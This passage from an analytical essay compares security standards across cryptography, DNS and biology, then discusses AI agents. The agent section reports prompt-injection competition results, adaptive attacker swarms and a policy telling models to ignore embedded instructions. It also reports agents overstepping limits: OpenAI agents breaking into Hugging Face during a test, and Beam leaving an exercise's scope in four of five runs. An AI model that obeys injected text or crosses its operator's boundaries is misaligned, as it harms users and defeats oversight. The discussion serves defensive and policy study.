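The attack does not break either standard. It is asymptotic, meaning that it beats older attacks only when the lattice is large enough. In an invented example, an old attack on a lattice of size *n* takes 2 to the power *n*/2 steps, and a new one takes 2 to the power 20(log₂ *n*)². The new attack is far faster at *n* = 10,000, with about 2³⁵³¹ steps against 2⁵⁰⁰⁰, but far slower at *n* = 256, with 2¹²⁸⁰ steps against 2¹²⁸. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep this size at 256 and add more components to reach higher security levels.

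The real figures come from *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers formed days earlier. CIRG estimated that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the two standards. Known attacks need far less computation and are already infeasible.

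CIRG nevertheless expects others to improve the attack soon, but doesn't know whether the improvements will matter in practice. Otto (2026) reported in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that Anthropic itself had become somewhat less confident in these lattices over the long run. NIST had already picked HQC, which relies on different mathematics, as a backup for ML-KEM. CIRG advised continuing the move to post-quantum encryption, using hybrids, and building systems in which one algorithm can quickly replace another.

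The other results, which remain secret, concern older cryptography still in use. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) wrote that these weaknesses "do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards", which use different mathematics, and that they pose no immediate threat to the public. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that neither the companies nor the government has identified the affected systems. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer quoted by Tsai, inferred from the NSA's wording that the common 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, and that the attack runs on ordinary computers.

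That is informed guesswork, but if Valsorda is right, cryptographers prepared for one danger and their work also addressed another that arrived sooner. This would be a strong argument for writing standards early, because the replacement was already finished and tested when governments suddenly wanted everyone to use it.

### How much of the web has moved

Cloudflare switched on post-quantum key agreement for all its customers' sites in October 2022, almost two years before NIST finished its standard. Browser makers then added it in updates. It protected 52% of human traffic to Cloudflare in the company's 2025 review (heise online, *Cloudflare Report*), over 65% by April 2026 (Cloudflare, 2026) and 73% by December (GeekRadar, *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next*, 2026).

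Most of this traffic was using the new key agreement within about 14 months of the final standard. No enforcing party punished the rest, so the standard isn't settled by the definition used here, although most people already have its protection. Gmail had to threaten senders to get them to authenticate their mail, but browser makers and Cloudflare controlled both ends of the connection, so Maria and her clinic didn't have to do anything.

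The figure covers only the link between a browser and Cloudflare. When Cloudflare has to fetch a page from the website's own server, it opens a second connection, which may still use the old method, as GeekRadar's *Cloudflare has two post-quantum charts. Only one counts requests* (2026) explains.

The connections behind the 73% still rely on older certificates, the signed files that prove a website's identity. Engineers left these for later because an impostor can't use recorded traffic and has to forge a signature during the connection. They also delayed because the new signatures are much larger. The smallest ML-DSA signature takes up 2,420 bytes, compared with about 64 for an elliptic-curve one, and a browser usually receives several. In December Cloudflare (2026) moved its deadline for the whole migration from 2029 to 2027, and it aims to be ready to issue new certificates by the end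 of March 2027. If elliptic curves turn out to be weak against ordinary computers, replacing the older certificates could become urgent.

### TLS and repair after release

Maria's browser and the clinic agree on their key using Transport Layer Security, or TLS. It began as Netscape's SSL in 1995, and the IETF published TLS 1.0 in 1999, 1.1 in 2006 and 1.2 in 2008. *Reactive and Proactive Standardisation of TLS* (Paterson and van der Merwe, 2016) describes the history of these versions as a cycle of "design, release, break, patch", and several of the patches failed.

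| Attack | Repair | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Bleichenbacher (1998) recovers a connection's secret from a server's error messages | A note in TLS 1.0 tells servers how to hide the errors | Researchers revived the attack, for example as DROWN in 2016 |
| Vaudenay (2002) reveals text through errors about padding | TLS 1.1 makes processing times nearly equal | Lucky Thirteen exploits the remaining differences in 2013 |
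| Renegotiation (2009) joins an attacker's data to a victim's session | A mandatory extension ties the two parts together | Triple Handshake gets around it in 2014 |
| BEAST (2011) recovers text from TLS 1.0 | TLS 1.1 had already removed the flaw, but few sites used it, so experts suggested the older cipher RC4 | Attacks on RC4 become practical, and the IETF prohibits it in 2015 |

The IETF had published a fix five years before the BEAST attack, but websites had not adopted it. Their emergency substitute was a cipher whose output researchers had long known to be biased.

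Paterson and van der Merwe attribute the cycle partly to compatibility. So many programs used TLS that the IETF preferred small repairs to replacing a weak part, and it tended to wait until an attack was practical. Academic incentives also played a role, because researchers got little credit for helping to write a protocol but could make a career by breaking one in use. The software for analysing protocols was also immature before 2008.

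For TLS 1.3 the order became "design, break, fix, release". The IETF published successive drafts, and researchers tried to break each one. Cremers, Horvat and colleagues modelled draft 10 in Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on a protocol, and found a possible attack on a new feature that lets a server request a user's identity partway through a connection. They reported it on the mailing list, and the IETF fixed it in the next draft. In February 2016 the working group met at a workshop with the academics, who could now publish in leading venues before the protocol was finished. The final version appeared in August 2018, after 28 drafts and more than four years.

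The two researchers also had reservations about the new process. Drafts changed so fast that an analysis could be out of date by the time it appeared, and the group still hadn't written down a full set of security requirements by the workshop. They thought it might have been better to set the requirements first, or to hold a contest like NIST's.

TLS 1.3 was a response to attacks, but these were mostly demonstrations by researchers, which count as warnings rather than harm. According to Van der Merwe's thesis, *An analysis of the transport layer security protocol*, a "deluge of identified weaknesses" prompted the IETF to start work. The early drafts removed one feature after another that attackers had exploited. TLS 1.3 therefore passes the first test, though it relied on lessons from earlier versions.

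### Network equipment that rejected the new protocol

Despite careful analysis, the IETF was not prepared for how network equipment between browsers and servers would handle TLS 1.3. Many companies and schools run firewalls and filters that inspect TLS connections, and some of these dropped any connection with an unfamiliar version number. In February 2017 Google turned on TLS 1.3 in Chrome, then turned it off after filters made by Blue Coat cut off users, including those on Chromebooks in a Maryland school district.

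The engineers solved the problem by disguising TLS 1.3 as TLS 1.2. A TLS 1.3 client puts the number for version 1.2 in the old version field, lists the versions it really supports in an extension that older equipment ignores, and makes the opening exchange look like a resumed 1.2 session. This solution took about a year to design and test.

Banks raised a different problem with TLS 1.3, which dropped a method of key exchange that let a company use its server's private key to decrypt recorded traffic on its own network. TLSeminar's *Understanding and Securing TLS* reproduces a message to Paterson from Andrew Kennedy of BITS, the technology policy division of a banking industry group. Kennedy warned that banks depended on passive monitoring to catch intruders, and that losing it could slow adoption. Paterson refused to support a change because the purpose of TLS 1.3 was a more secure internet,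 and told Kennedy that the banks had come very late. The old method would let anyone who later stole the key read years of stored traffic, so the IETF was probably right to remove it. Banks did lose a way to detect intruders, though they could have raised the problem years earlier.

By 2024 about 70% of popular websites supported TLS 1.3. By December 2026 at least 73% of human connections to Cloudflare used it, because that share used post-quantum key agreement, which browsers use only within TLS 1.3. So TLS 1.3 also passes the second test, provided that nobody has secretly stolen a great deal through the flaws in older versions. It couldn't prevent errors in the programs that implement it. In 2014 intruders used Heartbleed, a bug in the widely used OpenSSL library, to take about 900 social insurance numbers from Canada's tax agency, and no change to the protocol's design would have stopped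 them.

### DNSSEC, ready and mostly unused

The DNS directory originally gave a computer no way to check that an answer was genuine. Steven Bellovin of Bell Labs worked out in 1990 how an attacker could exploit this, but held back his paper until 1995. In January 1997, the IETF published DNSSEC, which adds signatures to the answers. The early design was too cumbersome for large domains such as .com, and a workable version followed in 2005.

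DNSSEC uses a chain of signatures. The clinic signs its records with a private key and publishes the matching public key. The domain above it, such as .com, signs a fingerprint of the clinic's key, and the root of the directory does the same for .com. A resolver, the server that looks up names for Maria, needs only the root's key to check the whole chain.

In July 2008 Dan Kaminsky, a security researcher, revealed how easily an attacker could fool a resolver without it. A resolver accepts the first reply to its query that carries the right 16-bit number, which has 65,536 possible values. An attacker can race the genuine server by sending forged replies with guessed numbers. If he gets in 100 of them per race, he has about a 0.15% chance of winning. If he loses, the resolver stores the true answer, perhaps for a day, and he has to wait until it expires to try again. At one race a day, he would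 need about 15 months for an even chance of success. Kaminsky's trick was to ask for names that don't exist, such as x1.clinic.example and x2.clinic.example, so that the attacker could start a new race as soon as he lost one. At ten races a second, he would have an even chance of success in about 45 seconds, and a winning reply could redirect the entire domain.

Software makers had secretly prepared a patch and released it together. It made resolvers send each query from a random port, so an attacker had to guess the port number as well. This multiplied the work by up to about 64,000, lengthening a 45-second attack to roughly a month. The US government ordered its agencies to sign their .gov names that August, and engineers signed the root in July 2010. Kaminsky's discovery clearly hurried DNSSEC along, but the patch removed much of the urgency, because each operator could install it alone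 and be fairly safe the same day.

Adoption has remained low for a protocol of this age. In 2025 about a third of internet users had resolvers that checked signatures, and only around 4% or 5% of .com names were signed. More than half of Dutch .nl names were signed, largely because the .nl registry gave a discount for signing.

Owners of .com names have little to gain from DNSSEC. If an attacker redirects Maria to a false clinic, TLS normally protects her anyway, because he lacks the clinic's certificate and her browser shows a warning. But a mistake with DNSSEC can make a site unreachable. In September 2021 the messaging company Slack hit a fault while turning it on and withdrew its keys, and some users then couldn't reach Slack for up to a day. Signing also requires cooperation from the company that hosts the records and the one that registered the name. Post-quantum signatures will make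 DNSSEC harder to deploy. Cloudflare's *1.1.1.1 now supports post-quantum DNSSEC, all 2,420 bytes of it* describes a resolver that can handle them, but one such signature is about twice as large as the usual limit for a whole DNS reply.

Thieves exploited this gap in April 2018, when they diverted traffic meant for Amazon's DNS servers and answered with false addresses for the site MyEtherWallet. They stole about $150,000 in cryptocurrency from visitors who ignored the browser warning. DNSSEC signatures would have let resolvers reject the false answers. The standard was ready more than a decade earlier, so it passes the first test but fails the second.

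### Recombinant DNA

Biologists faced a similar choice in the 1970s, when they learned to join DNA from different species and copy it in bacteria. Some feared that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to suspend the most worrying experiments. About 140 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 and agreed that most work could resume under precautions matched to its estimated risk.

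The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this into rules on 23 June 1976, less than two years after the letter. The rules defined four levels of laboratory containment, from ordinary good practice to sealed rooms, and banned some experiments. For riskier work, they also required biological containment, which meant using bacteria so weakened that they could not survive outside the laboratory. A university that broke the rules could lose its NIH funding. Private companies were free to ignore them, though most promised to comply.

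These rules pass both tests, since they covered most of the American laboratories doing such work before any recorded accident. But they may not have prevented anything. Later experiments suggested that the organisms were much less dangerous than people had feared, and NIH began relaxing the rules within three years. Critics complained that the scientists had mostly regulated themselves and had left biological weapons off the agenda. In *Nature* in 2008, Berg doubted that the method would work as well for newer disputes. He wrote that the scientists of 1975 had mostly worked for public institutions and could speak freely, whereas many now had commercial interests to protect.

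### Early and late spending in hospitals

Four or five histories are too few to establish that acting early is generally better. In *Proactive Versus Reactive Security Investments in the Healthcare Sector*, Kwon and Johnson (2014) looked for this pattern in 2,386 US hospitals and other healthcare organisations between 2005 and 2009. They classed a security investment as proactive if the organisation made it before a breach and reactive if it made it after one.

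They used a Cox proportional hazards model, a method that medical researchers use to study survival. It estimates the rate *h*(*t*) at which organisations that have lasted until time *t* then suffer a breach:

*h*(*t*) = *h*₀(*t*) × e^(β*x*).

Here *h*₀(*t*) is the baseline rate, *x* is a characteristic such as proactive investment, and β measures its effect. If e^β were 0.8, for example, those that invested proactively would have a rate one-fifth lower at every moment. Kwon and Johnson found that proactive investment was associated with fewer security failures and was more cost-effective than reactive investment. Outside pressure, such as a legal requirement, weakened the benefit.

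One weakness of the comparison is that the two groups may have differed before they invested. An organisation that invests after a breach may have been careless or an attractive target all along, while a well-run hospital is likely both to invest early and to avoid breaches for other reasons. The study also concerns individual organisations, and a hospital can act early by following a standard that others wrote after a disaster.

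Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) studied over 5,000 US hospitals and 938 breaches between 2005 and 2013, and separated hospitals that had made security part of their work from those that adopted it mainly for appearances. More security technology did not by itself reduce breaches, and symbolic adoption made the investment less effective. Many of the bare DMARC records that appeared after 2024 also look like symbolic adoption.

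### What the successes had in common

| Case | Common version | Ready before large recorded harm? | Widely used before it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-quantum key agreement | 2024 | Yes | Yes, between browsers and Cloudflare |
| Post-quantum certificates | 2024 | Yes | Not yet |
| TLS 1.3 | 2018 | Yes, but it drew on earlier attacks | Yes |
| DNSSEC | 2005 | Yes | No |
| Recombinant DNA rules | 1976 | Yes | Yes, in NIH-funded laboratories |

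Proactive standards exist, and some reached most of their users in time. Sceptics reply that these were easy cases. Cryptographers knew from Shor's result exactly which algorithms would fail, and they had 30 years to replace them. The biologists were a small community with one main source of funding. The designers of TLS 1.3 could learn from two decades of published attacks.

These points are all true, but DNSSEC makes it hard to attribute everything to mathematics. Its designers understood the weakness and had a sound remedy, but most domains never adopted it. Adoption required separate decisions from millions of domain owners. By contrast, a few browser makers and Cloudflare could give millions of people post-quantum encryption in ordinary updates, and NIH could reach laboratories through their grants.

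The cases also differ in the risk to early adopters. A browser that offers post-quantum key agreement can still connect to a server that doesn't support it, and TLS 1.3 spread only after its designers made it look like an earlier version to old equipment. But Slack took itself offline when it tried to adopt DNSSEC. A security standard that can disconnect its early adopters will probably need a subsidy, as in the Netherlands, or a mandate.

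It also mattered that encryption experts could recognise a failure before release. An attack on SIKE either recovered the key or didn't, and Tamarin could search for a sequence of messages that broke a stated rule of TLS 1.3. NIST and the IETF gave researchers a reason to look early, because researchers could earn credit by publishing a break of a candidate. The biologists had no comparable test for a dangerous bacterium, so they stopped the riskiest experiments first and then set strict limits that they could relax later. Such a pause can make up for some missing knowledge, but only if nearly everyone able to do the work agrees to stop.

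## The view that AI agents do not fit these precedents

The fifth view is that cards, email and encryption are a poor guide to what will happen with AI agents, because people securing agents lack the clarity that cryptographers had when preparing for quantum computers. Those cryptographers knew which algorithms they had to replace, and an attack on a candidate replacement either worked or didn't. Someone who holds this view would not expect the intervals in the earlier tables to recur, and would doubt that any specification can do for prompt injection what TLS 1.3 did for eavesdropping. The view rests on four claims about agents: no complete defence exists, harm can occur without an attacker, models change faster than standards, and a few companies build most of the leading models.

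### No complete defence to write down

Visa and the IETF mostly required defences that engineers already knew how to build. Some of these defences failed, as early versions of TLS did, but engineers could find the faulty part and replace it. Nobody has found a part of an AI agent whose replacement would solve prompt injection.

Databases once had a similar weakness, which programmers learned to fix. Suppose a hotel's website builds a database command by pasting in whatever a guest types as her name. If she types part of a command, the database may run it. The fix is to send the command with a blank where the name belongs, then send the name separately. The database treats anything that arrives in the blank as a name. In *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, Mostafavi (2026) lists this among several techniques that separate data from instructions in ordinary software. He argues that the separation breaks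 down in agents because they use natural language for both.

A language model has no such blank. Maria's request and a stranger's email reach it as one run of text, which includes the markers showing where each begins. Developers train models to give her words priority over the email's, but training produces only a tendency, which the right wording can overcome.

Developers also could not simply forbid an agent to act on anything it reads. Suppose the organiser of Maria's meeting writes, "Please book the hotel by the station, where we have a group rate." Maria probably wants her agent to act on that sentence, even though it is an instruction from somebody else. The agent has to judge what the sentence means and whether it serves her request, and an attacker can try to make it judge wrongly.

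### How often attacks succeed

In late 2025 Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran a three-week public competition with the UK AI Security Institute, NIST's AI centre and several AI developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. The 41 scenarios covered agents that use tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen. In most scenarios, an attacker had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and keep its final answer from revealing what had happened.

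The attackers succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3% of attempts, and they hijacked every model at least once. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attackers still found a way to hijack Opus in 13 of 37 scenarios. Successes accumulated at a fairly steady rate, with no sign that people were running out of ideas. The organisers also tried the successful Opus attacks against the other models, and 44% to 81% of them worked, depending on the model. This suggests that the models share a weakness, rather than that one developer made a mistake.

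Real attackers would usually find it harder to succeed than the contestants did, because the contestants could see the whole conversation before writing their attack and the organisers had asked companies to switch off the filters that normally surround a model. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their success rates as an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn, but the bound applies only to attacks people had thought of at the time.

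Models have since become much better at resisting those attacks. In a rerun of 2,679 successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro but 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that by autumn 2026, fewer than 1% of attacks carried over from the competition worked on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. Part of this improvement may reflect familiarity with the test, because the organisers gave each developer the attacks on its own models.

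Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind then tested models against a stronger attacker, a group of AI agents that revised their attacks after each failure. The agents had up to 320 tries in each of 100 scenarios. Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model tested, resisted the attacks in 66 scenarios. Three leading open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, each resisted them in one.

The attacker's ability mattered a great deal. Gemini 4 Argon withstood the first 150 tries in every scenario when weaker Gemini models attacked, but in only 87 scenarios when the attacker was another copy of itself. A model's security rating can therefore fall without any change to the model, because somebody has built a better attacker. Encryption has the same problem in principle, as the sudden breaking of SIKE showed, but cryptographers do not start with a scheme they know an attacker can break in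 a third of cases.

The same three open-weight models had looked almost perfect in a different test. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (Abdulhamid, Abuelsorour and colleagues, 2026), the AI company Reflection tried one fixed attack message on its own model, Beam, and ten others, in two sets of tasks.

| Open-weight model | Fixed message: attempts that succeeded | Adaptive attacker: scenarios in which it succeeded |
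|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.0% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.0% to 0.1% | 99% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.0% to 0.2% | 99% |

The columns are not directly comparable, because the first counts single attempts and the second counts scenarios with hundreds of tries. Reflection's attacker also wanted something harmful, such as a security code, whereas Google DeepMind's wanted a harmless but irrelevant action, which a model may be more likely to take. Even so, an auditor who relied on the fixed message would have passed three models that a persistent attacker could steer almost at will. Kurakin and colleagues describe a similar case from 2025, in which researchers defeated twelve published defences by adapting their attacks, raising success rates from nearly zero to over 90%.

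More training is not a reliable fix either. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection of attacks may be one attack repeated many times. Google DeepMind (2025) acknowledged that "no model is completely immune" and aimed to make attacks harder and more expensive. In June 2026, Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" in the architecture of generative AI, as Poireault (2026) reported in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*.

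### Limiting what a hijacked agent can do

The best reply is that a standard can be useful even if it does not prevent agents from being hijacked. The ban on storing magnetic-stripe data and the later move to chip cards both worked by reducing what a thief could gain from a break-in. A standard for agents could likewise limit what an attacker gains. Dziemian and colleagues call for designs that restrict an agent's abilities and keep untrusted text from controlling its actions.

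In one such design, Maria's agent would commit to a plan before opening any email. The plan would be to find the date of the meeting, search for trains, and show her the options. The organiser's message could supply a date, but no message could add a step that forwards her mail. An attacker could still supply a false date. The agent would also be less helpful when the right next step depends on the message's contents, as with the hotel's group rate. Developers will be tempted to relax the restriction for the tasks that customers most want to delegate.

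Filters and other defences outside the model can help too, though it is hard to tell how much. With Google's outside defences on, Kurakin and colleagues hijacked the older Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 of 80 scenarios. In another test without those defences, attacks hijacked the same model in 99 of 100. But that test used different scenarios, a stronger attacker and many more tries, so the whole difference cannot be attributed to the defences.

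In its current work on the subject, NIST also assumes that some attacks will succeed. On 9 November 2026 it published a draft of SP 2400-102, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2026), which classifies attacks on AI systems and the measures against them. NIST's announcement (2026) describes a focus on agents and on methods for "mitigating and managing the consequences of those attacks", a more modest aim than preventing them. The draft imposes no requirements and is open for comment until 18 December. NIST intends it as a common language for later standards. Mann and Christey decided not to wait for this kind of taxonomy when they proposed CVE.

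Prompt injection has no complete defence, which is a good reason to doubt that a specification will end it. This is a much weaker reason to doubt that agents will have security standards, because several older standards also worked by limiting damage.

### Incidents without an attacker

Card security and email authentication are meant to stop deliberate cheating. Agents can also cause incidents that nobody intended, as when OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test in July 2026. The US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA call such an event a "control incident" in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which uses "super intelligence" to mean advanced AI. In a control incident, agents take significant actions that breach their operator's limits without direction from the operator or an attacker.

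Gray Swan gave Beam hacking exercises with a defined scope. Beam stayed within the scope in all five runs of an exercise it could solve without leaving. In an exercise it could finish only by leaving the scope, it left in four of five runs. Five runs are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that an ordinary goal can lead an agent across a boundary without any planted text. Authentication would not have helped, because the requests did come from the agent.

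*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues, 2025) argues that agents that are safe individually can form an unsafe system. Suppose Maria's agent can read her calendar but cannot write to strangers, while a colleague's agent can write to strangers but cannot read her calendar. If the two agents exchange messages to arrange a meeting, the colleague's agent can send her appointments to an outsider. An assessor who certifies one product at a time will miss this, because each agent passes inspection on its own.

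One of the earlier histories concerns a hazard without an attacker, since NIH wrote its recombinant DNA rules to contain accidents. Incident response can also be much the same whoever caused the incident, since somebody has to notice it, stop it, preserve the evidence and tell those affected. NIST, NSA and CISA organise their ten voluntary practices around such stages and build on existing cybersecurity guidance. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the report of a May meeting with more than 400 participants, covers malfunctions and unintended actions as well as attacks. Its next steps include updating NIST's ordinary incident guidelines.

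These precedents weaken the argument, but containment is harder for agents. NIH required riskier work to use bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, and the bacteria could not work out how to escape. A capable agent may look for a way around a restriction that prevents it from finishing its task. Rules for containing agents will therefore need to be tested on the agents themselves, and retested as the agents improve.

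### Early rules and changing models

The IETF took more than four years to finish TLS 1.3, and NIST's contest for post-quantum algorithms took almost eight. A leading AI model may be out of date within months. If a regulator had responded to the 2025 competition by requiring agents to withstand the attacks collected there, recent Gemini models would now pass easily. But Google DeepMind's automated attacker would still hijack the best of them in a third of its scenarios, and companies would be spending money to pass a test that no longer measured how easily their agents could be hijacked.

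Premature security advice has caused trouble before. Experts responded to the BEAST attack by recommending RC4, a cipher that the IETF later prohibited. A requirement with a penalty is harder to withdraw than advice, because firms have paid to comply and assessors earn money by checking. Retailers complained that PCI DSS had made them replace good security systems with others that matched the rules.

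Even the vocabulary of AI security needs frequent revision. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) replaced the 2024 edition of NIST's taxonomy (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2024) after a year and added an index of attacks on agents. Dziemian and colleagues plan to update their competition every quarter for the same reason. In June 2026 NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, and presented it as support for continuously monitoring AI systems and updating their security.

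But rules on permission, logging and reporting depend much less on how a particular model behaves. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues trace the principle of least privilege, which gives a program only the access its task requires, to a 1975 paper, and the advice to limit an agent's access still follows it. Logging was one of PCI DSS's twelve requirements in 2004, and Verizon was still assessing it in 2023. A duty to report an incident within 24 hours makes sense whichever model caused it. NIST, NSA and CISA make a similar distinction, since they expect new technical solutions to change the details of their practices but keep the stages general.

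Specialists also rank these subjects highly. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports how more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and research ranked the work that most needs doing. Sharing information about incidents came second and permission frameworks for agents came third. The ranking shows what a small group thinks is urgent and does not predict which concerns will last. Some of the paper's authors also work for companies that sell AI audits or tools for overseeing agents. The paper discloses this conflict of interest, and RAND, the research institute behind the paper, asked independent reviewers to consider it.

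Durable rules can still lose some of their value. Dziemian and colleagues observe that the records of an agent's actions are already so long and complex that people can hardly inspect them effectively. A rule that requires logs may remain in force for decades, but it will protect Maria only if someone, or more likely another program, can interpret the logs. The reply therefore holds for the wording of the rules but only partly for their effect. It also leaves room for rules about model behaviour, provided they require developers to keep testing against current attacks rather than against a fixed list.

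### A few model makers and many deployers

The last difference could make agent standards arrive sooner than the older ones. Millions of domain owners each had to decide whether to adopt email authentication, whereas Gekker and colleagues note that a small number of private laboratories dominate AI development. The 13 models in Gray Swan's competition came from nine companies. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American governments helped write the resulting paper. The competition has continued in 2026, and several developers are jointly sponsoring a public contest with prizes for attacks on complete agent products.

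When one of these companies improves its model, everyone who uses the new version benefits without configuring anything. Google's Gemini went from being the most vulnerable model in the competition to being nearly immune to the same kind of attack in about a year. The closest precedent is post-quantum encryption, which spread quickly because browser makers and Cloudflare could switch it on for everyone else.

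Agreement among a few companies has its own risks. Microsoft and AOL could not make Sender ID the standard without other developers. The card networks did agree with each other, but they were slow to fix their own part of the payment system. AI developers might similarly settle on rules that leave most of the duties to their customers. They have a partial excuse, since the customer usually decides which mailboxes and payment accounts an agent can reach.

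Open-weight models weaken the developers' control further. Reflection released Beam under a licence that lets anyone use and modify it, so it cannot make people install a safer version or use its safeguards. Reflection's own agent software includes a short written policy telling the model to ignore instructions in the material it reads. With that policy, the success rate of the fixed attack on Beam fell from 3.1% to 0.3% in one set of tasks and from 3.6% to zero in the other. For another open-weight model, Inkling 1T, it fell from 43.4% to 1.1% in the first set. A business that runs either model in different software has to add such a policy itself.

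That precaution costs very little, but so does a DMARC record, and most of the domains in the largest recent counts still lack one. Gekker and colleagues point out that cost, limited staff and integration work can delay the adoption of existing security fixes. Model makers could therefore agree on common tests within a year or two while thousands of small firms continue to run old models with overly broad permissions. The history of email remains a good guide here, since the slow part there was also getting many separate owners to change their settings.

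## Do incidents cause standards or only set their timing?

The five views disagree first about what an incident does. If losses drive standards, somebody has to lose money before anyone bothers to write a rule. If engineers can act early, an incident at most hurries them along. People who debate this often mix up three claims:

- **Necessity:** no standard appears without an earlier incident.
- **Sufficiency:** a large enough incident will produce a standard.
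- **Timing:** an incident brings forward a standard that people had already drafted.

In the parcel locker example, thieves struck in 2001 and the makers agreed on a common design in 2006. Suppose a draft had been circulating since 2000 and the makers would have agreed on it in 2009 without the thefts. Then the thefts brought the agreement forward by three years but were not necessary for it. If a similar wave of thefts in a neighbouring country led to no common design, such thefts were not sufficient either. Someone who knows only the two dates can't tell whether the thefts caused the agreement or only set its timing.

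The claim that incidents are strictly necessary already looks doubtful, because NIH regulated recombinant DNA before any recorded accident. *Recalibrating risk* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017) adds the US Acid Rain Program of 1990, which no crisis preceded. To assess the other two claims, we need to look more closely at what happens after a disaster.

### Proposals waiting for a problem

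The political scientist John Kingdon gave the best-known account of how policy changes in a 1984 book based on interviews with people working on health and transport policy in Washington. He described three streams that mostly run separately: the problems that worry officials, the proposals that specialists refine, and politics, which includes the public mood and who holds office. In his account, a policy changes when someone joins all three while a brief opportunity lasts. He called a disaster that draws attention to a problem a "focusing event".

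Thomas Birkland narrowed the term "focusing event" so that researchers could measure it. His definition, quoted in *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), is that a potential focusing event is sudden and fairly rare, harms or threatens to harm a definable place or group, and becomes known to officials and the public at almost the same time. The word "potential" matters because many disasters change nothing. *During Disaster* also cites research in which single events rarely created an opening for policy change, but repeated experience of the same problem did.

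The attacks of 11 September 2001 show why Kingdon thought such events need to be accompanied by something else. Congress passed the Patriot Act within seven weeks, though the commission that investigated the attacks did not report until 2004. Legislators could move that fast because much of the text already existed. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, observes that the political right had wanted many of the provisions for years. Aviation specialists also used the attacks to promote existing ideas, some of which, such as better bomb detection, had little to do with how the hijackers got on board.

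The response to an incident also depends on what lawmakers can enact. After the Columbine school shooting of 1999, Americans blamed guns, video games, bad parenting and much else. Congress settled on harsher penalties and money for school security. Birkland explains that these were among the few measures it could realistically enact.

Birkland acknowledges that nobody can say how "focal" an event was until its effects are visible, so when an event doesn't lead to change, supporters of this account can always say it wasn't focal enough. Kingdon's framework also doesn't easily explain why policy often stays the same for decades. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes one answer, the "policy monopoly", in which a settled group controls both how people define an issue and who gets to decide it. Policy then can't change until that group loses control.

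### After oil spills, reactor accidents and financial crises

The book *Policy Shock* (2017), edited by Edward Balleisen and three colleagues at Duke University, compares how governments in the United States, Europe and Japan responded to these kinds of disasters. The responses ranged from cosmetic measures that hid inaction to tighter standards and reorganised agencies.

In *Trajectories of Crisis-Driven Regulatory Change*, an earlier presentation of the project, Balleisen (2014) listed factors that separate significant change from cosmetic change. They include how much work a government has already put into reforms that opponents then blocked, how severe the harm is, whether the crisis seems close to home, how persuasively people tell its story, and whether similar crises follow. He also warned that the process often takes a decade or more and asked whether the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil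 spill had led to only limited change. The US government finished its main rule on controlling offshore wells six years after the spill.

An earlier spill fits the timing claim well. Congress had been deadlocked over oil spill legislation for years when the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. DeLeo and colleagues credit the spill with breaking the deadlock and producing the Oil Pollution Act of 1990.

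People easily overestimate an accident's effect, as the history of American nuclear power shows. Birkland cites research by Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, who concluded that civilian nuclear power was "for all practical purposes, dead" by 1974, five years before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Yet many people believe that the accident ended the industry's growth.

The Fukushima accident of March 2011 is a better test, because every country saw the same event. Germany shut its oldest reactors almost immediately and decided that summer to close the rest by 2022. France kept its reactors. In 2002 Germany had passed a law to phase out nuclear power, and it had extended the reactors' lives only a few months before the accident. So the same accident led to very different policies, and the quickest response came from a country that could restore a recent law.

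*Financial Crises and Legislation* (Ohlrogge, 2022) tested the common belief that Congress passes major financial laws only after a crisis. The study ranked laws by how often later documents cite them. The belief fitted securities laws strongly but banking laws far less. A crisis therefore looks roughly necessary for major securities laws but not for major banking laws, even though Congress passes both.

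### Colonial Pipeline: an order in 19 days

On 8 May 2021 the Colonial Pipeline Company announced that it had shut down its pipeline because of a ransomware attack. The shutdown disrupted fuel supplies along the US East Coast. On 27 May the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which oversees pipeline security as well as airport screening, issued an order to pipeline operators. The National Security Archive (2021) describes it as the first set of national cybersecurity requirements for the sector.

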